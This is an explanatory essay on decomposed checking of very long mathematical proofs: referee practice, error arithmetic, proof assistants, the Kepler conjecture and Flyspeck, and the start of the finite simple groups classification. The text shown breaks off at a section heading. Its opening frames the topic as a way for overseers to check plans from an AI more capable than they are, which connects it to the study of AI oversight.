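# Refereeing very long mathematical proofs, and what it shows about checking plans in parts

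## What it takes to referee a long proof

A mathematical proof is an argument that a statement must be true, given assumptions that mathematicians already accept. Most proofs are short enough for one competent reader to check. Some run to hundreds or thousands of pages, so mathematicians split them into parts, have different people check each part, and judge the whole from their reports. This method, called decomposed checking, can apply to any long argument or plan. Its best-known trials in mathematics are the proof of the Kepler conjecture about packing spheres, which went to twelve referees; the classification of finite simple groups; and a disputed proof of the abc conjecture in number theory. If an AI system more capable than its overseers proposed a plan that none of them could judge as a whole, checking it in parts would be an obvious thing to try.

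A theorem is the statement that a proof establishes. A long proof usually passes through lemmas, which are intermediate statements that the author proves once and then uses in later steps. A step is the smallest part that a checker judges without splitting it further. For example, proving that the square of an odd number is odd takes very few steps. An odd number is one more than twice some whole number k, so we can write it as 2k + 1. Its square is 4k² + 4k + 1, which equals 2(2k² + 2k) + 1. This is also one more than twice a whole number, so it is odd.

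*Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (Greiffenhagen, 2024), which draws on interviews with 87 journal editors and 8 people who work for publishers, describes published proofs as arguments addressed to other specialists. Authors skip whatever they take to be routine, because a proof with every detail in it would be too long for anyone to take in. This leaves gaps, which are places where a proof doesn't give sufficient reason for a step, though the step may still be true. *Acceptable gaps in mathematical proofs* (Andersen, 2020) reports from interviews about refereeing that mathematicians often leave gaps on purpose.

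A referee is a specialist whom a journal asks to judge a paper before publication. The best journals often ask senior people for quick opinions on whether the result matters, then ask a technical referee, often somebody younger, to check whether it is correct. Editors usually use only one technical referee, because the work is so heavy that they hesitate to ask a second person to do it. Greiffenhagen's interviewees put the average at eight to ten hours a paper, though one called 50 hours "not unusual" and another remembered doing nothing else for about six weeks. For some papers, perhaps five people in the world can follow all the details, and when a paper combines methods from several fields, editors may look for a referee from each. So a long proof gets divided both because referees lack the time to check all of it and because nobody knows all the mathematics in it.

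### The rule that lets readers divide the work

A step is valid when its conclusion cannot be false while its premises are true. A proof can be written as a list of statements, each of which is either an accepted assumption or follows by a step from statements higher up. The first statement has nothing above it, so it must be an accepted assumption. If the first m statements are all true, statement m + 1 is also true, because it is either another assumption or the conclusion of a valid step from true premises. Repeating this argument down the list reaches the last line, which is the theorem. So if every step is valid and the steps connect, the theorem follows, whether one referee checked the whole proof or a hundred strangers each checked a few lines.

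Referees can divide a long proof among themselves because the validity of each step depends only on its premises and conclusion. Someone reading chapter 5 can take a lemma from chapter 2 as given, without knowing why it holds, while someone else checks chapter 2. In *The Social Epistemology of Mathematical Proof*, Andersen (2021) says that mathematics is so reliable partly because different experts can check a proof step by step, and the community accepts it only after a number of them have done so.

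It is easy to overlook whether the steps connect. A lemma used in chapter 5 has to match the one proved in chapter 2, with the same definitions and restrictions. Suppose chapter 2 proves something for all odd primes and chapter 5 applies it to the prime 2. Both readers can truthfully report that their chapter is in order, but the theorem is still unproved. The lemmas also must not depend on each other in a circle. Mathematicians can find circles by drawing a dependency graph, a chart of which lemmas rest on which others. The graph won't show a mismatch in wording, so somebody has to compare the two statements.

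In *How mathematicians obtain conviction*, Weber, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos describe the guarantee from even a flawless proof as conditional. The theorem is true if the reasoning is valid and the underlying system of concepts is sound. Referees mostly check whether the reasoning is valid.

### Gaps and false theorems

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in Cambridge on 23 June 1993. According to Greiffenhagen, who draws on Simon Singh's book about the theorem, two referees took a whole summer to understand it. One of them, Nick Katz, kept emailing Wiles about points he could not follow, and Wiles's answers showed that those points were not gaps. Then Katz reached one that Wiles could not answer, which Katz had missed earlier while listening to Wiles lecture on the proof.

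The proof needed a bound on the size of a certain algebraic object, which Wiles's method did not establish. He spent about a year trying to fix the proof, part of that time with his former student Richard Taylor. On 19 September 1994 he saw that an approach he had abandoned earlier could fix it. The corrected proof appeared in 1995, together with a paper by Taylor and Wiles that supplied a necessary part of it.

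During that year Fermat's Last Theorem was true, although nobody had a proof of it. A referee who finds a gap learns something about the argument but very little about whether the theorem is true. Showing that a theorem is false requires a counterexample or a proof of its negation. Even an outright mistake in the argument leaves the question open. Alfred Kempe's 1879 argument for the four-colour conjecture was wrong, even though the conjecture is true. One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees withdrew a paper at the last moment after finding a serious mistake while reading the printer's proofs, and somebody else proved the same result two years later.

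Referees mostly find gaps, too. The editors say that peer review rarely turns up serious mistakes, but that complaints of missing detail are routine. Usually the author resolves the complaint by writing a few more lines. Sometimes filling one gap forces changes throughout the paper. Occasionally the author and referee can't agree, because the author is sure of the proof and the referee is unpersuaded but can't name an error. One editor could get no opinions at all on a paper, and learned at a party that the specialists doubted the result but hadn't found the mistake yet.

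### The arithmetic of error

Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis pointed out in 1979 that confidence in each step of a proof is not enough for confidence in the whole proof. Weber and colleagues trace the worry back to David Hume, who wrote in 1739 that a mathematician's confidence grows each time he goes over his proof, and grows even more when his friends approve it.

Suppose a proof has 10,000 steps, and each step independently has a one in 1,000 chance of containing an error. The expected number of errors is 10,000 × 0.001 = 10, and the chance that there are none is 0.999^10,000, or about 0.00005. Suppose also that each referee catches 90% of the errors in what they read, and that the author correctly repairs every error they catch.

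| Who reads what | Errors expected to remain | Chance that none remains |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody checks | 10 | 0.00005 |
| One referee reads everything | 1 | 0.37 |
| Two referees read everything and miss errors independently | 0.1 | 0.90 |
| Two referees read everything and miss the same errors | 1 | 0.37 |
| Two referees read half each | 1 | 0.37 |

If referees work independently, each new one cuts the expected number of remaining errors by a factor of ten, so a third would raise the chance of a clean proof from 90% to about 99%. A second referee who overlooks the same errors as the first adds nothing. Splitting the proof between two referees halves the time but catches no more errors than one referee would, because each step is still read only once. A team that divides a long proof needs at least two independent readers for every part to reach a 90% chance that the whole proof is clean.

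Partial overlap in what referees miss does nearly as much damage. If one error in twenty is of a kind that no referee would notice, half an error is expected to remain however many people read the proof, and the chance that the proof has no errors never rises above about 61%.

Andersen, Andersen and Sørensen (2020) argue in *The role of testimony in mathematics* that each further expert who finds no error makes a substantial error less likely, because experts with different backgrounds and preferences check a proof in different ways. That is a reason to choose readers who differ. But referees' descriptions of their work to Greiffenhagen suggest that their checks are not always independent. They look for the known bottleneck of the problem, read that part closely, and pass over what seems plausible. One said he opens a 70-page paper at page 37, because he already knows where the difficulty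 has to be. Two specialists who expect errors in the same places will read the same pages closely and skip the same ones.

The model also treats all steps as equally risky and all errors as equally bad, whereas many errors are easy to repair and theorems are often true even when their proofs contain errors. It omits mismatches between two parts, which may be invisible to anyone who reads only one of them, and mistakes in older papers that the proof relies on. Finally, it assumes that referees read every step and agree on which ones are valid.

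### How people judge steps

In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs* (Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues, 2013), 109 research mathematicians judged a short undergraduate calculus argument purporting to prove the standard result that the integral of 1/x is ln(x) + c. The argument swapped a limit and an integral without justification, and such a swap is not valid in general. For example, suppose a function equals n between 0 and 1/n and 0 everywhere else. The area under it is 1 for every n, but as n grows the function shrinks to 0 at every point, so the limit of the areas is 1 while the area under the limit is 0. The swap happens to be valid for the integral of 1/x, so the argument had a gap but no false step.

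Weber and colleagues report that 29 of the 109 (27%) called the argument valid and 80 (73%) called it invalid. Half of the applied mathematicians accepted it, compared with 17% of the pure mathematicians. The researchers then told everyone that a mathematician had objected to the unjustified swap. More than 80% in both groups found the objection reasonable, but 24 of the 29 who had accepted the argument said the objection did not make it invalid. They disagreed with their colleagues about how much an author may leave unsaid, rather than simply overlooking the swap. This makes it awkward to divide a proof among readers, because one reader may mean something weaker by "valid" than another does.

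Mathematicians can agree on proofs, and they seem to disagree mainly about unusual methods and borderline gaps. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, showed five arguments to 94 mathematicians, who split over a visual argument and a computer-assisted one. The mathematicians regarded both as atypical and knew that many of their colleagues might judge them differently. A very long or very new proof may well contain more such methods and gaps than a textbook exercise does.

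Mathematicians who doubt a step in a proof often check it without fully proving it. In a 2008 study that Weber and colleagues describe, eight mathematicians each read six to eight short arguments and were unsure about an assertion 77 times in total. They worked out a proof of the assertion 15 times, sketched how a proof might go but left out significant details 33 times, and tried examples, sometimes only one, 19 times. In a survey of 54 experienced referees, 43% agreed that they often settle a doubt about a statement by checking one or more well-chosen examples and then read on, while 28% disagreed.

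Examples can mislead badly. The claim that 1141n² + 1 is never a perfect square for a positive integer n is false, but its smallest counterexample is greater than 10²⁵.

Line Edslev Andersen's interviews with referees, published in 2017 and 2020, cover only seven mathematicians, but they support the same conclusion. As Greiffenhagen summarises them, referees typically do not check every detail. They compare a result with what they already know, look closely at whatever seems surprising or suspicious, and take the author's reputation into account. Of the 54 referees in the survey, 39% said that a trusted author's name often makes them very confident in a proof, and 41% said that it does not. Checking selectively is reasonable, because one reader with a working day or two has to focus where errors are most likely. But the model's 90% catch rate is an average over steps that referees check with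 very different amounts of care, and they may not read a routine-looking step at all.

### Formal proofs

A formal proof spells out every inference, down to the axioms, in enough detail for a program, rather than a person, to check the steps. Mathematicians write formal proofs in software called a proof assistant. Turning an ordinary proof into a formal one is called formalization. *Lean* (De Moura, 2026), a talk by the chief architect of the proof assistant of that name, uses the fact about odd numbers from above.

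The example first defines a natural number n as odd when n = 2k + 1 for some k. The formal statement, which is the theorem written in the proof assistant's language, is "odd n → odd (n * n)". It means that if n is odd, then n times n is odd too. The proof takes such a k for n, uses 2k² + 2k as the corresponding number for n², and leaves the algebra to an automatic routine.

Users don't have to trust that routine, because every proof, whether a person or a program produced it, goes to the kernel, a small part of the proof assistant that accepts or rejects each inference. De Moura demonstrates this with a faulty proof that 3 is odd, meaning that 3 = 2k + 1 for some whole number k. The proof gives k as 2, and the kernel rejects it because twice 2 plus 1 is 5. It would accept 1. Lean has several independent kernels, so a suspicious user can run the same proof through another one. The kernel also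 checks how the parts of a proof fit together. A later proof can use a lemma only in the form in which it was proved, which rules out the reader's slip with the prime 2.

The drawback of proof assistants has been the labour they require. Deriving 2 + 2 = 4 from the usual axioms of set theory takes more than 26,000 steps, according to Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI*, a German article on proof assistants. In practice, Lean's users don't start from the axioms, because they share a library, Mathlib, which de Moura says has more than 270,000 theorems. Even so, Floris van Doorn of the University of Bonn told Spektrum that a single textbook page takes days or even weeks to formalize when all the concepts it needs are already in the library.

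People still have to check that the formal statement matches the theorem they meant. If someone left the "+ 1" out of the definition of "odd", the definition would describe even numbers. The theorem would keep its name, and an equally short proof would work, since (2k)² = 2(2k²). The kernel would correctly accept it as a proof that the square of an even number is even.

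## The Kepler conjecture: twelve referees, then a formal proof

Mathematicians have checked the very long proof of the Kepler conjecture in both ways, first with referees and later with proof assistants. The conjecture is that no arrangement of equal balls can fill more than π/√18 of space, or about 74.05%. The face-centred cubic packing, familiar from a grocer's pyramid of oranges, reaches that density. Johannes Kepler claimed in a 1611 booklet that no tighter packing was possible. The conjecture does not imply that this packing is the only densest one, since shifting its layers gives infinitely many others that are just as dense.

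Wu-Yi Hsiang, then at Berkeley, published a 100-page proof of the Kepler conjecture in 1993, and Thomas Hales answered in 1994 with explicit counterexamples to parts of it. Szpiro (2006) reports in *Proving the Proof* that Hsiang stood by his paper, but most mathematicians did not believe it. Hales (2024) recalls in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* that the quarrel made the whole research area "toxic" for a few years. When he and his student Samuel Ferguson announced their own proof in August 1998, Hales hoped this history would make a journal move quickly.

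### The proof of 1998

The density of an infinite packing depends on all of its balls at once, so Hales and Ferguson first had to replace it with a claim about a few balls at a time. The natural approach is to cut space into cells, one per ball, and show that no ball fills more than 74.05% of its cell. One such cell is the Voronoi cell, which consists of all the points closer to the ball's centre than to any other centre. Voronoi cells are enough to prove the two-dimensional version of the conjecture, about discs in the plane, but they fail in three dimensions because twelve balls can surround a central one so that its cell is a regular dodecahedron, and the ball fills about 75.47% of that. Regular dodecahedra don't fit together to fill space, so there must be looser cells nearby, but an argument about one Voronoi cell at a time can't take them into account. Hales began trying other ways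 to cut up space around 1989 and eventually used a hybrid of two standard ones.

With the right partition, any packing denser than Kepler's must contain a ball whose immediate neighbours are packed around it in an unusual way. Hales and Ferguson described each such cluster by a graph, with a node for each neighbouring ball and a line between two nodes if their balls are close together. They proved that the graph of any counterexample must meet a long list of conditions, and they called graphs that meet them "tame". A Java program then searched for all the tame graphs and found a little over 5,000.

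They still had to show, graph by graph, that no real balls could form a counterexample with that pattern. The distances and angles in a cluster obey nonlinear relations, which are hard to work with, so Hales and Ferguson weakened them to linear ones. *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2017) gives a toy example. To show that no x satisfies both x + x² ≤ 3 and x ≥ 2, one can replace x² with a new variable y and keep only the fact that y ≥ 4. The conditions become x + y ≤ 3, x ≥ 2 and y ≥ 4, which no numbers satisfy, so no x satisfies the original conditions either. A linear program is a problem of this kind with many more variables, and standard software can solve it quickly. If the weakened conditions have a solution, the original ones might still have none, so the software has to split the problem into cases and try again with tighter conditions. The 1998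 proof used about 100,000 linear programs.

The linear conditions rest on about a thousand nonlinear inequalities. One of these is that a certain function of a tetrahedron's edge lengths never exceeds a certain constant when all six edges are between 2 and 2.51 long. Hales and Ferguson proved such inequalities with interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. For example, it can show that x − arctan(x) is positive for x between 1 and 2. The first term lies between 1 and 2 and the second between about 0.785 and 1.107, but this only shows that the difference lies between −0.11 and 1.22. The range includes negative numbers because the calculation doesn't use the fact that x is the same number in both terms. Cutting the range of x at 1.5 solves the problem. In the lower half the difference is at least 1 − 0.983 = 0.017, and in the upper half it is at least 1.5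 − 1.107 = 0.393.

Cutting takes a lot of computation with six variables, because halving every side of a six-dimensional box gives 64 smaller boxes, and halving every side of those gives 4,096. Much of the work between 1995 and 1998 went into sharper estimates that needed fewer cuts.

The finished proof had four parts: the mathematical text, the list of graphs, the linear programs and the nonlinear inequalities. An omission in any of them could invalidate the proof. If the Java program skipped a tame graph, for instance, the proof would not rule out a possible counterexample.

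The computer files took up over three gigabytes. Hales, Harrison and colleagues (2009), in *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture*, count well over 50,000 lines of code by Hales alone. Ferguson had written another 137,000 lines, many of them duplicates. By comparison, a simplified computer proof of the four-colour theorem needed fewer than 3,000 lines. Hales and Ferguson had at least written their programs for the inequalities separately, in different languages, so that they could compare results and find bugs.

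### Twelve referees

The *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading mathematics journal, asked Hales for the proof in 1998. According to Plus, an online mathematics magazine, the editors expected the checking to be hard but hoped that a complete verification would build confidence in computer-assisted mathematics. Robert MacPherson, the editor in charge, appointed a panel of twelve referees led by Gábor Fejes Tóth of the Rényi Institute in Budapest. His father, László, had published the first detailed strategy for proving the conjecture in 1953 and was also the first to suggest using computers.

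Most of the reviewing took place in a three-year seminar at Eötvös University in Budapest. As Szpiro describes it, the referees made consistency checks, reconstructed the thinking behind each step, and studied the assumptions and logic behind the programs. They also tested specific assertions in detail, with some computer experiments, and found them essentially correct every time. Reading all the code, with its inputs and outputs, was not feasible, and rerunning the programs would have settled little, since a program can run without errors and still compute the wrong thing.

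The referees did not check the code line by line. The Java program that listed the tame graphs ran to more than 2,000 lines, and the published papers only sketched how it worked. A single omission there could invalidate the proof, but Hales and colleagues say that the referees gave the program no more than a passing glance.

In July 2002 Fejes Tóth reported that the panel was 99% certain the proof was sound. The referees had found no errors or omissions, but they could not be absolutely certain without checking every line of code. MacPherson then wrote to Hales that the referees had been unable to certify the proof and would never be able to, "because they have run out of energy". He later told Plus that the attempt at complete verification had failed.

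The 99% figure seems to have been a judgement rather than a calculation. The editors who introduced the full proof in print wrote that the referees had gained a strong conviction that its approach was essentially correct. The referees based that conviction on a good understanding of the strategy and a sample of the details. A sample is weak evidence when a single failure matters. If exactly one of the 1,000 inequalities were false, referees who checked 100 of them at random would have had a 90% chance of missing it.

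The same editors blamed the proof's complicated tree of cases and its many inequalities with little internal structure. Referees usually save time by reading closely only at the known bottleneck. This works badly on a thousand separate inequalities, because an expert can't tell from most of them where to look.

The manuscript made refereeing even harder. It consisted of five papers, with slightly different notation and definitions in each. Szpiro compares them to lab reports that Hales and Ferguson filled out as the computer finished each part. Even the project's own members later had trouble finding their way around the proof. Hales had labelled the computations, but a search of the website for "CALC-821707685", which the published proof cites, found nothing.

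MacPherson had asked for a clearer version of the proof, but the authors had declined to spend another year on it. In his letter, he wondered whether the referees would have reached a definite answer if they had started with a clearer version. That can't be known, but Hales's eventual rewrite exposed a problem that the panel had missed.

### What the journal published

The *Annals* published an abridged version in 2005, and *Discrete and Computational Geometry* gave a whole issue to the full proof in 2006, nearly eight years after submission. Szpiro reports that the *Annals* board had planned to add a note warning that proofs of this type may be impossible to review in full. Hales says the editors issued a general policy on computer-assisted proofs at the time of publication.

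The Annals of Mathematics will consider computer-assisted proofs of exceptionally important theorems, according to its *Editorial Board* page. The human part of such a proof reduces the problem to something a computer can handle, and referees check this part for correctness in the traditional way. They might not check the computer part line by line, and will instead look at how the authors "eliminated or minimized possible sources of error", as quoted by Hales. According to Plus, the journal had previously used teams of referees to check the computer sections thoroughly, whereas the new policy accepts evidence of the authors' precautions instead.

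The American Mathematical Society's *Guidelines for the Submission, Refereeing and Publication of Computer-Assisted Proofs* (2017) put more weight on what outsiders can inspect. They call for enough detail for experts to validate the proof, and say independent researchers should be able to examine all the relevant calculations. Following them makes a later check possible but doesn't ensure that anyone will do it.

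### Rewriting the proof

In January 2003, at a mathematics meeting in Baltimore, Hales announced a project to write a formal proof of the conjecture. He called it Flyspeck, a word that contains the letters F, P and K in order, for "Formal Proof of Kepler". He expected it to take 20 work-years. The team finished on 10 August 2014, after roughly that much work. Hales writes that he started the project out of frustration, to bypass the referees, though he also believed that formal proof would become central to mathematics. Some mathematicians had no interest in either kind of computer proof. Pierre Deligne, at the Institute for Advanced Study, said, "I believe in a proof if I understand it."

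Flyspeck formalized a new proof, which the team called the blueprint. It follows the same general outline as the 1998 proof but differs in most of the details. Every week Hales considered whether he would make more progress by formalizing the proof he had or revising it first, and until shortly before the end he chose to revise. For some years the revision went badly, because the hybrid cells of 1998 were so complicated to describe in full that the text grew to nearly 600 pages, and Hales feared it would reach 1,000. In 2007 Christian Marchal introduced a simpler way to divide space, which made the text much shorter but required more cases and longer computations. Hales switched to it and published the result as a book, *Dense Sphere Packings*, in 2012.

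In the new version, the problem about a central ball and its neighbours takes only a few lines to state. The balls have radius 1, so their centres are at least 2 apart. Each ball whose centre lies between 2 and 2.52 from the centre of a given ball gets a score, which falls linearly from 1 at distance 2 to 0 at distance 2.52. The claim is that these scores never add up to more than 12. In the face-centred cubic packing, twelve balls touch the central one and the next nearest are about 2.83 away, so the total is exactly 12. Only clusters of at most fifteen neighbours need to be considered, and the tame graphs now describe the clusters whose total might exceed 12.

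Hales and his collaborators also rewrote the proof so that many people could work on it at once. They made the chapters as independent as they could, broke long proofs into short lemmas, and stated every hypothesis explicitly. Adams reports in *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics* that the main text had about 700 lemmas, each with a cash bounty, and that Hales assigned them to anyone who asked. He accepted any proof that added no new axioms and proved the agreed statement under the agreed name, and he reran each one before adding it to the project. Around ten people had work accepted.

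Under this arrangement, contributors mostly did not need to trust each other. Hales did not have to know whether somebody in Hanoi was careful or how a script worked, because HOL Light, the proof assistant that most of the team used, would reject a bad proof from anyone. The twelve referees had no such check, so when one of them reported that a passage was sound, the others had to trust that judgement or read the passage themselves.

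Dividing the work still caused trouble where the parts met. At one stage the project had three libraries for handling lists, each with slightly different conventions. A more serious mismatch involved the word "planar", which describes graphs that can be drawn on a flat sheet without crossing lines. In the graph search, it meant any graph that a particular procedure could build by drawing one loop after another, while in the main text it meant a structure that satisfies Euler's formula, which relates the numbers of nodes, lines and regions. A human reader would probably have accepted one word for both. The kernel treats them as separate definitions, so the team had to prove how the two were related before using the graph search in the main argument.

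### Errors in the original

While preparing the blueprint, the project found a gap in the 1998 text. The lines of a cluster's graph divide a sphere around the central ball into regions. For one of its main steps, the proof assumed that these regions were simple polygons, whose boundaries never meet themselves. A ring-shaped region, for example, is not a simple polygon, because it has an inner and an outer boundary. The 1998 text claimed that a proof for simple polygons would also cover all the other cases, but its argument for that claim was incomplete.

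Hales and colleagues supplied the missing argument in the revision, published in print in 2010. The argument takes up about thirteen pages under the heading "Biconnected graphs". A graph is biconnected if it stays in one piece when you delete any single node. If you draw such a graph in the plane without crossings, every region has a simple boundary.

The gap was in the main estimate, which Hales and colleagues call the most technically challenging part of the original text. They also call the gap the most significant error that the project found. It was unrelated to the computer code that had exhausted the referees. Twelve specialists had spent years on the proof and reported no omissions, yet this one was in the written argument, which journals still expect referees to check for correctness. The referees were right about the proof overall, since its approach was sound and the authors could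 repair it.

Formalization also uncovered a bug in the part of the Java program that used symmetry to save time. The original search never executed the faulty code, so its output was correct. In an early draft of the blueprint, however, the bug caused two graphs to be left out. Referees who tested only the 1998 output could not have detected it. The original list was complete but contained many duplicates and some graphs that were not tame, and the first formal version cut it from 5,128 graphs to 2,771.

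The team also corrected hundreds of small errors. Because they formalized the blueprint, they do not claim to have verified that the original proof or its code is free of errors. The formal proof supports the theorem, but it supports the original argument only where the two overlap.

### Four parts on two systems

These are the counts from the 2017 account, for processors running at about 2 GHz where it gives a speed:

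| Part of the proof | What the computer had to check | System | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main text | The reduction of the conjecture to the other parts | HOL Light | About 5 hours |
| Tame graphs | A list of 18,762 graphs, after a search through about 2 billion | Isabelle | A few hours |
| Linear programs | 43,078 programs | HOL Light | About 15 hours |
| Nonlinear inequalities | Several hundred, cut into more than 23,000 | HOL Light | About 5,000 processor hours |

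The list of graphs is longer than in 1998 because the blueprint changed the definition of "tame". Gertrud Bauer and Tobias Nipkow formalized the graph search before most of the other work began. They used Isabelle, which can turn a definition into an ordinary program, run it quickly and accept the result as a theorem. HOL Light carries out every calculation using its basic rules of inference, which makes its kernel easier to trust but large searches very slow.

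Bauer and Nipkow proved that their search never discards a tame graph. They needed this guarantee because a missing graph could be a real counterexample. They did not need to prove that every graph the search keeps is tame, because the linear programs then eliminate any extra ones. Having to prove only the first claim let them use simpler tests and write a shorter proof.

Flyspeck saved work on the linear programs in a different way. Finding out that a set of conditions has no solution can take a lot of computing, but confirming it can be easy. For example, the conditions x − 1.42y ≤ 3.15, x + y ≤ 6 and x ≥ 5 cannot all hold. Multiplying the second by 1.42 and adding it to the first cancels the y terms and leaves 2.42x ≤ 11.67, so x is at most about 4.82, which contradicts x ≥ 5. Outside software found such multipliers for Flyspeck, and HOL Light only had to multiply and add. Nobody had to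 trust the outside software, because bad multipliers would not have produced a contradiction.

The nonlinear inequalities were proved in much the same way. An ordinary program first found how to divide each box and how precise each calculation had to be. HOL Light then followed those instructions to prove the inequality. This part took so long because HOL Light did all the arithmetic by logical inference, without the processor's built-in decimal arithmetic. A second run at Radboud University in October 2014 gave identical results after about 9,370 processor hours.

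Nobody ran the whole proof in one session. In a single HOL Light session, the team proved that the Kepler conjecture is true if the nonlinear inequalities hold and the list of tame graphs is complete. They then had to combine this result with the proofs of those two assumptions.

The team had spread the inequalities across about 600 separate sessions of HOL Light, which normally cannot accept a theorem from another session without proving it again. So they built a modified version that computes a short fingerprint of the theorem, the axioms in use, and every definition the theorem depends on, down to the kernel, because these determine what the theorem means. It accepts the theorem only if another session has proved one with a matching fingerprint. The team used this version only to reassemble the inequalities, which also confirmed that none had been lost when they were distributed.

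The list of graphs was harder to handle because no existing tool could translate the Isabelle proof into HOL Light. So the team translated the Isabelle statement and every definition it uses by hand, then assumed the translated statement in HOL Light. Both systems generated the list from the same file.

### What still has to be trusted

The kernel of HOL Light has ten rules of inference and a few hundred lines of code, which other researchers have examined closely and partly verified by formal proof. Hales and colleagues write that experts consider HOL Light extremely unlikely to accept a false theorem unless somebody deliberately tampers with it. They also quote Mark Adams, who worked on Flyspeck, advising auditors to "assume malicious intent, rather than use arguments about the improbability of innocent error".

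Adams lists several ways in which a formal proof can mislead. The files may fail to produce the theorem when somebody else runs them. The theorem may not mean what people think it means, because a definition contains a mistake or the software displays the theorem ambiguously. An added axiom may contradict the others, which would make everything provable. The proof assistant may have a bug, as virtually all have had at some point, including the two Flyspeck used. Proofs from separate sessions may not fit together.

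Rerunning the files deals mainly with the first of these. According to Hales, the team, the computer scientist Josef Urban, and an anonymous referee of the 2017 paper have each run every part of Flyspeck. Adams remarks that watching hundreds of screens of output go by is hardly a thorough check.

Someone has to read the formal statement to check that the computer proved the right theorem. The statement is that for every packing of balls of radius 1 there is a number c such that, for every radius r of at least 1, a sphere of radius r contains at most πr³/√18 + cr² centres of balls. Kepler's claim follows by a short calculation. Each ball has volume 4π/3 and the large sphere has volume 4πr³/3, so N balls take up N/r³ of the large sphere, apart from balls that cross its edge. Dividing the formal bound by r³ gives a density of at most π/√18 + c/r. As r grows, c/r shrinks to zero, which leaves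 Kepler's bound of π/√18.

The team stated the theorem without volumes or limits so that a reader would have fewer definitions to check. They also proved simple facts about the remaining definitions. For example, they showed how closely a standard series approximates π/4, which confirms that their π is the usual number.

In 2016 Adams published a partial audit. He recorded every inference in the main text, about 1.3 billion of them, and replayed them in HOL Zero, a proof assistant he had designed to be especially trustworthy. This took about six hours. The replay produced the same theorem, and the proof had added no axioms. He also replayed the recording in a stripped-down HOL Light, to guard against an unknown flaw in HOL Zero. He then began working through the definitions in the theorem.

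The audit left all three computer parts as assumptions, and Adams did not review their detailed statements, which he says would be a mammoth task. He also acknowledges that he could not offer the independent audit he recommends because of his role in Flyspeck. According to the 2017 account, the replay in HOL Zero "effectively eliminates any risk of error in the proof", but this can only apply to the part he replayed.

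Hales calls the hand translation from Isabelle "the weakest link in the entire Flyspeck project". The 2017 account gives a reason why a theorem of this kind can be moved safely between the two systems. No tame graph in the list has more than fifteen nodes, so in principle the whole claim could be written as an enormous but finite true-or-false problem, with the same answer in both systems. That argument assumes that both systems contain the same claim, so it doesn't rule out an error in copying a definition, which someone can only find by comparing the two versions.

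Hales traces much of the difficulty to the age of the code. He wrote the procedure for drawing planar graphs around 1993, with no thought of proving anything about it. Two decades later, his Java program had been translated into ML, then Isabelle, then HOL Light, and he had to verify the HOL Light version. He describes this work as very unpleasant and concludes that people should never try to verify code unless its author wrote it with verification in mind.

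In unpublished work in 2018, Freek Wiedijk automatically translated the graph search from Isabelle into an ordinary programming language, and John Harrison turned the result into HOL Light definitions, partly by hand. Alexey Solovyev estimated from experiments that HOL Light could carry out the classification in about 3,000 hours. Doing so would bring the whole proof into one system, but somebody would still have to check that Harrison's definitions agree with the ones Hales had translated earlier. In his retrospective, Hales describes the merger as work in progress.

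There is little sign that anyone has redone the proof in a newer system. In *Kepler conjecture (optimal sphere packing in ℝ³)*, Morrison sets the theorem as a problem for Lean users and cites Flyspeck as its formal verification. The recent AI-assisted formal proofs about sphere packing concern dimensions 8 and 24, where the mathematics is different.

Adams's concerns have nevertheless come up among Lean users. In *Flyspecking Flyspeck*, a November 2025 post on their discussion forum, Chow (2025) asked for instructions on exporting a Lean proof and validating it with separate software. He added that even this check might not be fully independent, because an auditor would be tempted to use the same version of GMP, a library for arithmetic with large numbers, as the original proof. A bug in GMP could then affect both runs.

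## The classification of finite simple groups

Hales and Ferguson wrote their whole proof themselves, so the *Annals* could give it to a single panel. The classification of finite simple groups has about a hundred authors and no single manuscript. The project's leaders declared the proof finished in the early 1980s, but one of its cases had no complete proof until 2004.

### Groups and their building blocks

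A group is a set of operations in which doing any two in a row has the same effect as a single operation in the set, and each operation has an inverse in the set that undoes it. The rotations that leave a cube looking the same form a group. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) counts 24 of them, since any of the cube's six faces can end up on top in any of four orientations. The moves of an hour hand by whole hours form a group with twelve members. Moving the hand forward 7 hours and then 8 has the same effect as moving it forward 3.

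The moves by 0, 3, 6 and 9 hours form a smaller group inside the clock group, because any two of them add up to another multiple of 3. If we count moves that differ by a multiple of 3 as the same, only three different moves remain, and these form a group too. So the group of 12 splits into a group of 4 and a group of 3, and the group of 4 splits into two groups of 2. A five-hour clock gives a group that can't be split, because 5 is prime.

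A subgroup (a smaller group inside a larger one) can split the larger group only if it is normal. This means that if you undo any operation g of the larger group, do an operation from the subgroup and then do g, the result is always in the subgroup. For example, the six ways to shuffle three cards form a group. The three shuffles that move every card round by the same number of places (zero, one or two) form a normal subgroup. Swapping the first two cards, together with doing nothing, forms a subgroup that isn't normal, because swapping the last two cards, then the first two, then the last two again swaps the first and third, which is not in the subgroup.

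A group with more than one member is simple if its only normal subgroups are the whole group and the one that contains only the identity. Every finite group breaks down into simple groups, and by the Jordan–Hölder theorem these are the same however the group is broken down. They resemble the prime factors of a number in this respect, but different groups can have the same simple groups. For example, the rotations of a six-hour clock and the shuffles of three cards both give a group with two members and a group with three, but the order of two moves matters only for the shuffles.

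### The theorem

The classification says that every finite simple group is one of these:

- a clock group with a prime number of hours, which mathematicians call a cyclic group of prime order;
- an alternating group, which consists of the shuffles of five or more objects that an even number of swaps can produce;
- a member of one of sixteen infinite families of "groups of Lie type", which are mostly built from matrices over finite number systems;
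- one of 26 sporadic groups, which belong to none of these families.

Some authors count a borderline member of the third class, the Tits group, as a 27th sporadic group.

Émile Mathieu discovered the first five sporadic groups in the 1860s and 1870s, and Zvonimir Janko found the next in 1965. Solomon (1995), in *On Finite Simple Groups and Their Classification*, counts 21 sporadic groups discovered between 1965 and 1974. The Monster, the largest sporadic group, has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements. Bernd Fischer and Robert Griess predicted it in 1973, and Griess constructed it in 1980.

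To prove the theorem, mathematicians had to show that the groups on the list exist and that there are no others. They could study the listed groups one at a time, but showing that the list is complete was much harder because the proof had to cover every possible finite simple group.

### Sorting a smallest counterexample

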